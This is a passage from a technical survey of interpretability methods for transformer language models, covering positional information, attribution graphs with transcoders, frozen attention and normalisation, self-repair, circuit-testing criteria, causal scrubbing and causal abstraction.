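To test whether the discrepancy affects performance, Wang and colleagues continued training LLaMA-2-7B on long sequences of several documents each, with a mask that blocked attention between documents. One version numbered the words continuously through the sequence, and the other restarted the numbering with each document. With exact arithmetic, the two versions would give identical results.

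The researchers tested both versions on RULER, a benchmark that includes finding facts in long texts. Restarting the position numbers gave a higher score in 14 of 17 comparisons across three training sets, with an average gain of 0.6 points. The largest gain, from 70.87 to 73.34, was on texts of 64,000 tokens. Their explanation is that giving first tokens different position numbers confuses the model.

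This is weak evidence, because small rounding differences can send two training runs in different directions, as different random starting weights would, and one may score slightly higher by luck. Wang and colleagues averaged scores over five checkpoints from the end of each run, which reduces fluctuations within a run but not differences between runs. They also do not report RULER scores for the same trained weights in float32, which would test the effect of the arithmetic directly. If the gain is real, it suggests that the extra position information hurts performance, since the model did better when its first tokens all had the same number.

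The proposed remedy, AnchorAttention, gives all the documents in a sequence one shared first token, usually the start marker. Tokens in each document can attend to this shared token but not to other documents, and position numbering continues through the whole sequence. Rounding still occurs, but the token it affects most has a fixed position and little meaning of its own. On texts of 128,000 tokens, a model trained this way scored 66.15, compared with 62.75 for ordinary attention, 64.31 for separated documents and 65.75 for separated documents with restarted numbering. Training took less than half as long as with ordinary attention. Most of the improvement over ordinary attention could come from separating the documents, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of rounding.

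### Absolute position without rounding

Even in exact arithmetic, a transformer with RoPE can get information about absolute position from its causal mask. Kim and colleagues found that the mask distorts RoPE's relative pattern of attention in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. The shift test cannot detect this, because adding 16 to every position number leaves each word with the same number of predecessors and so doesn't change the information from the mask. A model can therefore contain absolute positions even if it passes the test perfectly in float32.

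Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, describe two sources for this information. One is the softmax. If the logit at distance d is f(d), and positions start at 0, the attention weight from word i to word j is

exp(f(i − j)) / [exp(f(0)) + … + exp(f(i))]

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator gains a term with every position. The other source of position information is the first token, which can attend only to itself. If every text begins with the same start marker, that token's activations are always identical, and later tokens can use it as a fixed reference point. Removing the mask from three trained models reduced the measure of absolute position in their attention to between 9 and 35 per cent of its original level.

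Ruscio and colleagues also searched one model's activations for the single direction that best predicted position, and removed it. The position effect in attention fell by only 3 per cent, compared with 17 per cent when they switched off 52 randomly chosen heads. So the direction that best predicted position was not the main one through which position affected attention. They did not establish whether the effect matters for the models' performance.

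*Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction for a variant of RoPE whose position numbers repeat. Moving the point of repetition by one token changed some logits by about 21, but, as the paper notes, this does not show whether trained layers use the change. A second test therefore kept a relevant word and a distractor at fixed distances and altered only the prompt's length. Attention to the relevant word ranged from 5.4 to 7.5 per cent, and from 7.6 to 7.7 per cent in a corrected version. This is evidence of an effect inside the trained model, but not of an effect on its answers.

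### Which channels a graph leaves out

The mask is the clearest case of a model relying on one of these sources for position information, but it is hardly an omitted channel. A correct computation graph of a language model has no edges from later words to earlier ones, and an analyst could work out from the graph that the number of incoming edges reveals a word's position. The mistake is to describe the model as having no position information.

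The graph includes padding if the analyst draws the border zeros as inputs, but not if they describe a layer only by its filter. There is excellent evidence that position can be decoded. Networks probably also rely on it for tasks such as labelling pixels, though the published comparisons changed the resolution as well.

Only the bfloat16 effect is missing from every graph that assumes exact arithmetic. It changes attention weights consistently enough across texts that a probe could probably detect a shift in position numbers, although Wang and colleagues did not train one. But there is no good evidence that any model relies on this effect.

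## What attribution graphs of language models hold fixed

Analysts sometimes leave a channel out of a graph deliberately, because including it would make the graph too complicated to read. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for drawing attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature of a language model contributed to later features and to the output on one prompt. The method holds fixed the weights with which attention heads combine information from different words and the numbers by which normalisation divides. Both depend on the input, so fixing them removes from the graph two routes by which one part of the model affects another. On some prompts, the step that most needs explaining happens through the attention weights.

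### Replacing the MLP layers

Individual neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, so a graph of neurons is hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained transcoders. A transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input. It has many more units, called features, than the MLP has neurons, and training penalises it for activating many features at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as the presence of the word "digital".

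In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the activation vector at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = J(E_ℓ x_ℓ) and ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

where E and D are matrices of learned weights, and J sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for a research model with 18 layers had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical word, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active ones and an error of 21.7 per cent.

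If these reconstructions replace all the MLP outputs, the errors can compound from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested such a replacement model on prompts that the original 18-layer model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time.

To explain a particular output, researchers build a more accurate local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model once and record its attention patterns (the weights each head gives to the words available to it) and its normalisation denominators. The local model uses these as constants. At every layer and word position, it also adds an error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.

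Each error term becomes an error node, which has edges to later nodes but none coming in, so an analyst who traces a path back to one cannot trace it any further. The other nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt and the likely outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the least influential nodes and edges before anyone reads the graph.

### Why the contributions add up

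Without its position encoding, an attention head's output at word q is

Σ_k α_qk M x_k

where x_k is the vector at word k, M is a matrix of the head's weights, and α_qk is the attention weight from q to k. The attention weights normally depend on the vectors through the softmax function, so a change in one vector can alter every term. If the attention weights are constants, each word's contribution is proportional to its own vector, and the contributions simply add. Similarly, normalisation with a fixed denominator just multiplies a vector by a constant.

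The transcoder's features take the place of the MLP's own nonlinear functions. Only fixed multiplications and additions then lie between one feature and the next. Let a_s be the activation of an earlier feature s, and let w_st be the combined strength of all direct routes from s to a later feature t. The edge from s to t has the value a_s w_st, and

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_st

where h_t is the value that feature t compares with its threshold. The sum also includes edges from words and error nodes.

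The incoming edges account for the whole of h_t, but only for one set of attention weights and denominators. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that reads images as well as text, calls the result a "complete additive explanation", which is arithmetically correct for those fixed values. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states more clearly that the direct effects are exact but exclude a feature's influence on attention patterns.

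The local model's output is guaranteed to match the original model's exactly on the prompt for which the analyst built it, because the error term supplies whatever the transcoder got wrong. The outputs would match even if the transcoder always returned zero, since the error nodes would then contain the entire MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. To find out whether the local model works in the same way as the original, an experimenter has to make the same change to both and compare their responses.

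### Two answers that depend on attention

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier word "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output itself. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied from that word.

The likely reason is induction heads, which earlier research found in small transformers. These heads attend to the word that followed a previous occurrence of the current word. Here the current word is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed it the first time. That relation determines the attention pattern, which the graph holds fixed.

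In a simplified version, one head at the final word splits its attention between "Sally", with an attention score of 2, and another word, with a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If full attention to "Sally" would raise the output by 5, the head raises it by 4.40, and the graph shows an edge of 4.40 from "Sally". If the score of 2 comes entirely from a feature that marks a word as following "Aunt", removing that feature would give both words a weight of 0.5 and reduce the contribution from "Sally" to 2.50. The feature then accounts for 1.90 of the 4.40, but the graph has no edge for that effect.

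The same problem arises when Haiku is asked in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph attributes this answer to a feature that is active on the words after "(B)", but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that were active on correct answers, and showed by intervening on them that they mattered. They could only guess how these features directed attention to the right option.

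The omission is harder to notice when the rest of the graph looks informative. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the letters they contribute, while "National" has little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing attention patterns. If so, it appears unimportant because the method holds those patterns fixed.

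### Scores based on error nodes

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes two scores that measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and words instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that an analyst can trace back to the prompt's words without passing through an error node.

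Suppose an output receives 80 per cent of its input from a feature F and 20 per cent from an error node. F receives half of its input from a word and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score is between 0.5 and 0.8, because it counts the explained part of each node's input even if some of that input traces back to an error node.

For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 using cross-layer transcoders. With ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is probably lower with ordinary transcoders because their paths are longer, and error nodes can contribute at each additional step. On another prompt, the average path from word to output had 3.7 steps with ordinary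 transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

A shorter path may also be less accurate. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from ordinary transcoders shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph combines the repeated features and hides this process. If the original model works by mutual reinforcement, the cross-layer graph shows the wrong mechanism, even if its replacement score is higher.

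Neither score measures what is missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph. If a transcoder reproduced every MLP output perfectly, there would be no error and both scores would be 1, but the graph would still take the attention pattern as given. Error nodes show where an explanation stops and how much is missing, but the graph has no equivalent marker for frozen attention.

Error nodes can also make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request disguised with odd capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

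Later work has tried to separate kinds of error. *DifFRACT* (2026), which draws attribution graphs for an image-generating diffusion model, gives MLP error and truncation error separate nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a transcoder reconstructs the MLP outputs from how well the whole model works with the transcoders in place. The replacement score, despite its name, is a measure of the first kind. In that paper, the transcoders' reconstruction error was within the range of the substitutes built from the original neurons. But with the transcoders in place, the model's output probabilities differed substantially more from the original's than with any neuron-based substitute. Low error at each layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole replacement model behaves like the original.

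Graphs also normally omit inactive features, although their inactivity can be important. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan, an analyst may need to know what kept the features for declining inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

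### Changing both models

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the local replacement model responds to interventions as the original model does. They altered the activations at one word in both models and measured the resulting changes at later layers. One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

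Two changes with the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8, or 0.4, so a difference in direction alone could account for the error after one layer. Over more layers, the directions gradually diverged and the predicted sizes became badly wrong. The largest transcoders had smaller reconstruction errors, but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of change and considerably worse at predicting its size.

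The experimenters also froze the attention patterns in the original model, so their results measure how well the local model matches the original in everything except how a change would redirect attention. The match would probably be worse if attention were free to respond, because the local model can't reproduce that response.

They also froze attention when they tested particular explanations, such as by suppressing the features for "Digital" and checking whether those for the letter D weakened. A direct edge is almost certain to pass this test, because the intervention follows the same fixed weights that the program used to calculate the edge, so the informative results are those further along the path. In a broader test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. This is good evidence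 that the graphs identify many of the features that matter when attention stays fixed, but it doesn't test the omitted route.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Attention is a designed part of the model with a known formula, and Ameisen and colleagues listed its omission first among the specific limitations they discussed, so an analyst can go back and examine it. Thompson had no equation for how his grey cells affected their neighbours, and first had to discover that they did. Before Anthropic's method appeared, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also treated the attention step separately, first finding a linear circuit for one input and then examining the attention scores involved in it.

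Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to add this step to attribution graphs in July 2025. Before softmax, the score between a query word q and a key word k is x_qᵀ W x_k, where W combines the head's query and key weights. If each vector is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

x_qᵀ W x_k = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W v_j) + remaining terms

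Here a_i and u_i are the activation and direction of a feature at the query word, and b_j and v_j are those of a feature at the key word. The remaining terms contain constants and reconstruction errors. If each word has 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs. The program sorts them by size so that an analyst can start with the largest.

The analyst also has to know which heads produced each edge. Transcoder features may be several layers apart, and information can pass through a different head, or none, at each layer. With ten heads per layer and five layers between two features, there are 11⁵, or about 160,000, combinations, not counting the different words the information could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by placing features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation vector as a sum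 of features but do not approximate an MLP's computation. An edge that passes through an MLP is therefore no longer exactly linear, and may describe the model only for inputs very close to the original.

With this method, the "Aunt Sally" graph includes the missing explanation. One set of heads first carries information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" by matching features for first names with features for titles that precede names. At the second "Aunt", the relevant heads then attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

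To test this explanation, the experimenters suppressed the features for aunts' and uncles' names on the word "Sally", but only in the features' effect on the attention scores of a chosen group of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The experimenters had to intervene on about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads.

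In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads attend to words with the "correct answer" features. They do this somewhat on any prompt, and more strongly when the text calls for a choice between options. When the experimenters suppressed a "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to A or C, the model's answer changed as they expected. They could not fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other words.

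Another example shows why the identity of the heads matters. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". In both graphs, features on the word "banana" led to features for a plausible or an implausible statement. The "banana" features did not clearly explain the difference, but different heads carried the edges. One set attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and the other when it did not. Changing the colour feature in the scores of these heads from yellow to red was enough to turn "Yes" into "No".

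### Competition and word position

Kamath and colleagues' method explains an attention score, but a head's output depends on the attention weights, and softmax computes each weight from the scores of all the words. A feature that adds 2 to every word's score doesn't change the weights, but a list of contributions to one word's score would still show it as a large positive influence. The other words' scores are available, but the analyst has to find the important comparisons by hand.

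Part of an attention score can also depend on word position information that is absent from the features, because rotary position encoding acts inside the attention layer. For example, if a text mentions several aunts, the model may need to attend to the most recent one. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called ACC++, which needs no replacement model. For one attention head and one pair of words, ACC++ splits the output of every earlier component into the directions that the head's scoring matrix responds to. It ranks these signals by their effect on the attention weight after softmax, then removes them, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. A signal that raises all scores equally is not counted, because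 it leaves the weight unchanged. For models with rotary encoding, ACC++ rotates the vectors first so that the scores include position.

On prompts like the one about Mary and John, the average graph for Gemma-2 2B had 215 edges, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method that used a linear approximation to attention. The new version also defines signals more narrowly, so including softmax can't account for the whole reduction. Automatically written descriptions passed a statistical test for 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The method treats each MLP as a single node, so it omits the internal steps that transcoders are meant to reveal.

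Other researchers replace attention layers with more interpretable ones. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, a substitute layer with thousands of simple heads, only a few of which are active at a time. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has combined Lorsa with transcoders in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The team calls the combination a Complete Replacement Model because it replaces both attention and MLP layers. Like a transcoder, a Lorsa layer can imitate the original layer's output without using the same mechanism.

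Researchers can also simplify the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's heads attend to fewer words. Across ten attribution graphs, 90 per cent of the attribution through attention came from 16.1 times fewer pairs of words and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in GPT-2. This makes attention much easier to trace, but the explanation applies to the retrained model and might not hold for the original.

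### Normalisation as a second frozen route

Freezing the normalisation denominators has received less attention, although Ameisen and colleagues suspect it is why their local model predicts the size of changes poorly. After an intervention, the real model recalculates the denominators, but the local model keeps the old values.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the effect of this recalculation in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. An attention head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through later heads or MLPs. If nothing else in the model changed, ablating the head would lower the score by that amount. The actual drop is often smaller, which is called self-repair. Later heads and MLPs can compensate for the ablation, and so can the final normalisation.

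Let S be the denominator before ablation and S′ the denominator after it. If nothing but the final normalisation responds, the new score is S/S′ times the sum of the old score and the change in the head's direct effect, ΔD. The score therefore changes by

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × ΔD

A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it tends to shorten the vector. S′ is then smaller than S, and the final normalisation amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 8, of which the ablated head contributed 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the new score is 7.5 × 1.02 = 7.65, a drop of 0.35. With the denominator frozen, the predicted drop would be 0.5, so a 2 per cent rescaling has offset 30 per cent of the head's direct effect.

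Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The layer normalization denominator fell on 90.66 per cent of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, on 98.75 per cent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. Across several models and many layers, they estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of an ablated head's direct effect on average.

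They warn against treating 30 per cent as a precise figure. It covers only the tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The ratio of rescaling to direct effect also varied so widely that they limited each value to between 0 and 100 per cent before averaging. The average could therefore partly reflect a minority of tokens on which the rescaling exceeded the whole direct effect. Elsewhere the paper describes the figure as a share of self-repair, although the calculation divides by the direct effect. There is strong evidence that rescaling often weakens the measured effect of ablation, but how much it typically does so is uncertain.

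Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair through normalisation is a side effect of ablation, which can produce activations that no real text would. It doesn't show that normalisation's role in the model is to compensate for a lost head. They suggest freezing normalisation during ablation, or at least not replacing a head's output with zero.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) used this kind of freezing as a control. In GPT-2 Small, three heads help supply the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Ablating all three reduces the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads take over. The paper searched for the backups by ranking every other head by how much the effect of ablating it grew once those three were gone. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup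 head 94.1 per cent of the time.

Rescaling could have produced this result without any backup heads. Removing the main heads may shrink the denominator and so amplify the contributions of all the other heads. To check, Gong and colleagues repeated the ablations with the denominators fixed at their original values. The backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Backups now ranked ahead of other heads 98.3 per cent of the time, more often than before.

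The two results are compatible because rescaling affects every head, while only some heads take over the lost task. If S/S′ is 1.02, the direct contribution of each remaining head grows by 2 per cent even if its output is unchanged. Gong and colleagues' measure uses squares, so it would grow by about 4 per cent. This raises the scores of heads that do nothing new, which makes the real backups harder to identify. Fixing the denominators removes this general increase but leaves most of the backups' growth, so that remaining growth must have another cause.

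The percentages in the two papers measure different things, however. Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent is a share of one ablated head's direct effect, averaged over several models. The backups' 20 per cent loss of growth is based on a squared measure of their effects, in one circuit of one small model. An analyst can't use either figure to correct an attribution graph. For a particular graph, the analyst would have to repeat the intervention in the original model, once with its denominators frozen and once with them free to change.

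## Testing a circuit by intervening on its parts

Freezing a denominator tests one influence that the analyst already suspects. Most published tests check a whole proposed circuit by intervening on the network's parts. These tests are good at detecting when a circuit leaves out part of the computation graph, but much worse at detecting when the graph itself leaves out a channel. An experimenter can ablate or replace only what is on the graph, so a channel missing from it keeps running during the test.

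### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit and applied them to their explanation of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect which name occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

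They measured performance by F, the average difference between the right name's score and the wrong name's. For the full model M, F(M) is 3.56. To measure F for a circuit C, they ran the same model but ablated every head outside C, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that mention three unrelated names. This average preserves information about grammar but not about which name is repeated.

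A circuit C is faithful to a model M if the difference in their performance, |F(M) − F(C)|, is small. Here the difference was 0.46, and the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

Faithfulness can miss a backup. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and needs only one of them to work, a circuit with just one is perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

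to be small for every set K of parts in C, where C \ K means C with K ablated as well. Removing the one known mechanism leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model carries on with the other. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search that built up K one head at a time found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. The circuit is therefore incomplete.

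The third criterion, minimality, requires every part v to matter in some situation. For each v, there must be a set K of other parts in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Each of the 26 heads made a difference of at least 1 per cent of the original score, a lenient threshold.

A smaller circuit that left out the known backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score came within 0.1 of the full model. On faithfulness alone, it would have ranked above the more complete circuit.

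Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads. The MLPs and layer normalisation ran as usual in every measurement, and the model could not do the task when the experimenters ablated all the MLPs after the first layer. The figure of 87 per cent therefore describes 26 heads running with every MLP in the model. Readers can allow for this because the MLPs are on the graph and Wang and colleagues state that they did not ablate them. A channel omitted from the graph contributes to the result in the same way, but nobody knows to allow for it.

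### Parts without a path to the output

Ablation can expose an omitted channel when a part with no path to the output affects it. Thompson found the grey cells on his chip this way, in his clamping search. A part that has a path but no effect is much less informative. Ablating all the name mover heads lowered GPT-2's score by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over.

Comparing the effects of ablation with the paths in the graph is less informative for a transformer. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so almost every part has some path to the output. The main exceptions are activations at later words, which the causal mask keeps away from earlier predictions, and activations from other examples in the batch. If ablating either changed a prediction, the graph would be missing a route, as it is for a model with expert-choice routing. An edge already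 connects two heads in successive layers, so an additional influence between them would be hard to distinguish from the known one.

There is also no mismatch when the omitted route joins two parts of the circuit. Suppose the diagram shows parts A and B each copying an input x, and the output adding the two copies. In the real system, B also receives A's value through a route the diagram omits, so B equals x + A. When x is 1, A is 1, B is 2 and the output is 3.

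This incomplete description meets all three criteria. Ablating everything outside A and B leaves the output at 3, so the circuit is faithful. Setting either A or B to 0 lowers the output to 1, so both parts are necessary. Removing A, B or both also has the same effect on the circuit as on the whole system, because the unlisted route operates in each.

### Running the description alone

Calculating the output from the diagram reveals the mistake, because the diagram gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the real output is 3. Simulating a system or rebuilding it from other components does the same check, since the copy contains only what the analyst put in. Thompson's evolved circuit kept working while he clamped the cells he considered irrelevant, but the simulation and the rebuilt version could not tell the tones apart.

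A copy can still match the original for the wrong reason if the analyst learned how the parts behave by watching the original. In the example, an analyst who recorded B's input and output would conclude that B doubles its input. A copy built with that version of B outputs 3, as the original does. The error shows up only when the analyst makes the same change to both systems. With A set to 0, the copy outputs 2 and the original outputs 1.

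Explanations of language models can rarely be run without the model they explain. The local replacement models behind attribution graphs are partly independent, but they take their attention patterns from the original run, and their completeness scores do not count that as a gap. Wang and colleagues ran their 26 heads only inside GPT-2, but their verbal description is a procedure that anyone can follow: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the one that remains. The procedure gives no answer if both names occur twice, so they predicted that the model would struggle with such sentences. GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time when an extra sentence repeated the right one, compared with 0.7 per cent normally and 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated the wrong one. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition, but it provides little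 evidence about the individual heads, and Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests which parts matter, but not what they do. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test of both. The analyst supplies a graph of the model, a simpler graph representing the proposed interpretation, and a list of which nodes correspond. The test then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the interpretation is right.

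Suppose each input contains three numbers, and the interpretation is that node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second, node D computes whether either is, and node C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the experimenter may replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), since the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input. A program works backwards from the output, choosing replacements at random for each node's inputs, then for the inputs to those, and so on. If the interpretation is correct, the model should perform as well as before, even though its activations now come from many inputs.

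Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. More detailed versions also specified where these heads get their information. Performance was scored so that 100 per cent is the model's normal performance and 0 is its performance with shuffled labels. The score was 88 per cent when the hypothesis included the details for the first two heads, 84 per cent with those for the third, and 72 per cent with both. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, which give more chances to expose an error.

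Causal scrubbing works well when the missing route is on the model's graph. A first hypothesis about induction heads in a two-layer model treated several pathways as irrelevant, so causal scrubbing cut them, and the hypothesis recovered only 35 per cent of the model's performance. Allowing information to flow along those pathways raised this to 86 per cent.

If a route is missing from the model's graph, the program has no activation there to replace. Redwood Research requires this graph to give the same output as the model on every input in the dataset. The graph is usually the running program divided into pieces, so it meets this requirement whatever those pieces do inside. Rounding, for instance, works the same way in the scrubbed run as in a normal one.

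The test can also pass a hypothesis that leaves out parts of the graph. Some attention heads suppress a rule of thumb when it does not apply. On inputs where it does apply, these heads only make the answer worse, so a hypothesis that ignores them can appear to account for all of the model's performance. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever that would change the score most.

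Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that few researchers had taken up the method, partly because it makes their explanations look bad. He thinks the explanations really are unimpressive. Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after these results.

### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction researchers test a proposed algorithm by interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which they use the algorithm to predict the patched network's output. One algorithm for the sentences about Mary and John has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, and outputs the other person's name. The experimenter patches the activations thought to hold this variable from the network's run on one sentence into its run on another, and makes the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy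 is the percentage of sentence pairs for which the network's output then matches the algorithm's.

As a precaution, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) concentrates on pairs where the swap changes the output. Otherwise, a patch with no effect would count as a success whenever the predicted answer stayed the same.

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so later work uses distributed alignment search. This method learns a rotation of the activation vector that gathers the variable into a few coordinates. The experimenter swaps those coordinates and rotates the vector back. Training chooses the rotation that makes the patched network agree with the algorithm most often. The method's developers report about 85 per cent accuracy for Alpaca, a language model, on a simple reasoning task, even with inputs unlike those used to find the rotation.

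This test can reveal some omitted channels. If the variable also reaches the output by a route that the patch doesn't touch, the output will still partly depend on the old value and accuracy will fall. But accuracy can stay high if the omitted route begins after the patched activations, because it then carries the new value too. A low score doesn't establish that the analysis has omitted a channel. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that an analyst who tests the wrong activations may miss structure that exists.

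### Mappings that fit any algorithm

A rotation is a restricted kind of mapping between activations and variables. Causal abstraction itself does not require the restriction, and without it the test loses its meaning. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under five assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, with respect to interventions that copy values from other inputs. The assumptions are:

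- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- in every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables
- the network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Because every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input from them. The mapping can also turn a swapped variable into activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires, because every output is reachable. The mapping therefore does the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

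Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings, using small invertible networks. In one experiment, the task was to judge whether two pairs show the same relation. With rotations, accuracy dropped in the third layer of a trained network, which would normally suggest that the layer no longer represents the variables in a simple form. With the flexible mappings, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer of the trained network and still exceeded 80 per cent in an untrained network with random weights.

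Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm for the giving sentences on the Pythia language models, which have 31 million to 410 million weights. The flexible mappings reached 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The two smallest models fail to learn the task even after full training, but the algorithm could be aligned with them too.

A mapping of this kind can fit an algorithm to a network even if the algorithm omits a channel the network relies on. If every algorithm fits, a high score is not evidence that the description is complete.

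The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, and training often failed to find one that generalized. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. For one algorithm, which copies the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly give every input different activations, but their argument assumes exact numbers, and on a real computer, rounding can give different inputs the same activations.

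Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. They grant that a network implements an algorithm even under a very complicated mapping, because the mapping lets an experimenter control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they think such a mapping may explain little. In their view, a good explanation should predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, which requires a mapping that uses variables natural to the system. They consider linear mappings a sensible restriction for many networks, though not necessarily all, and they know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have shown that a causal variable is represented non-linearly.

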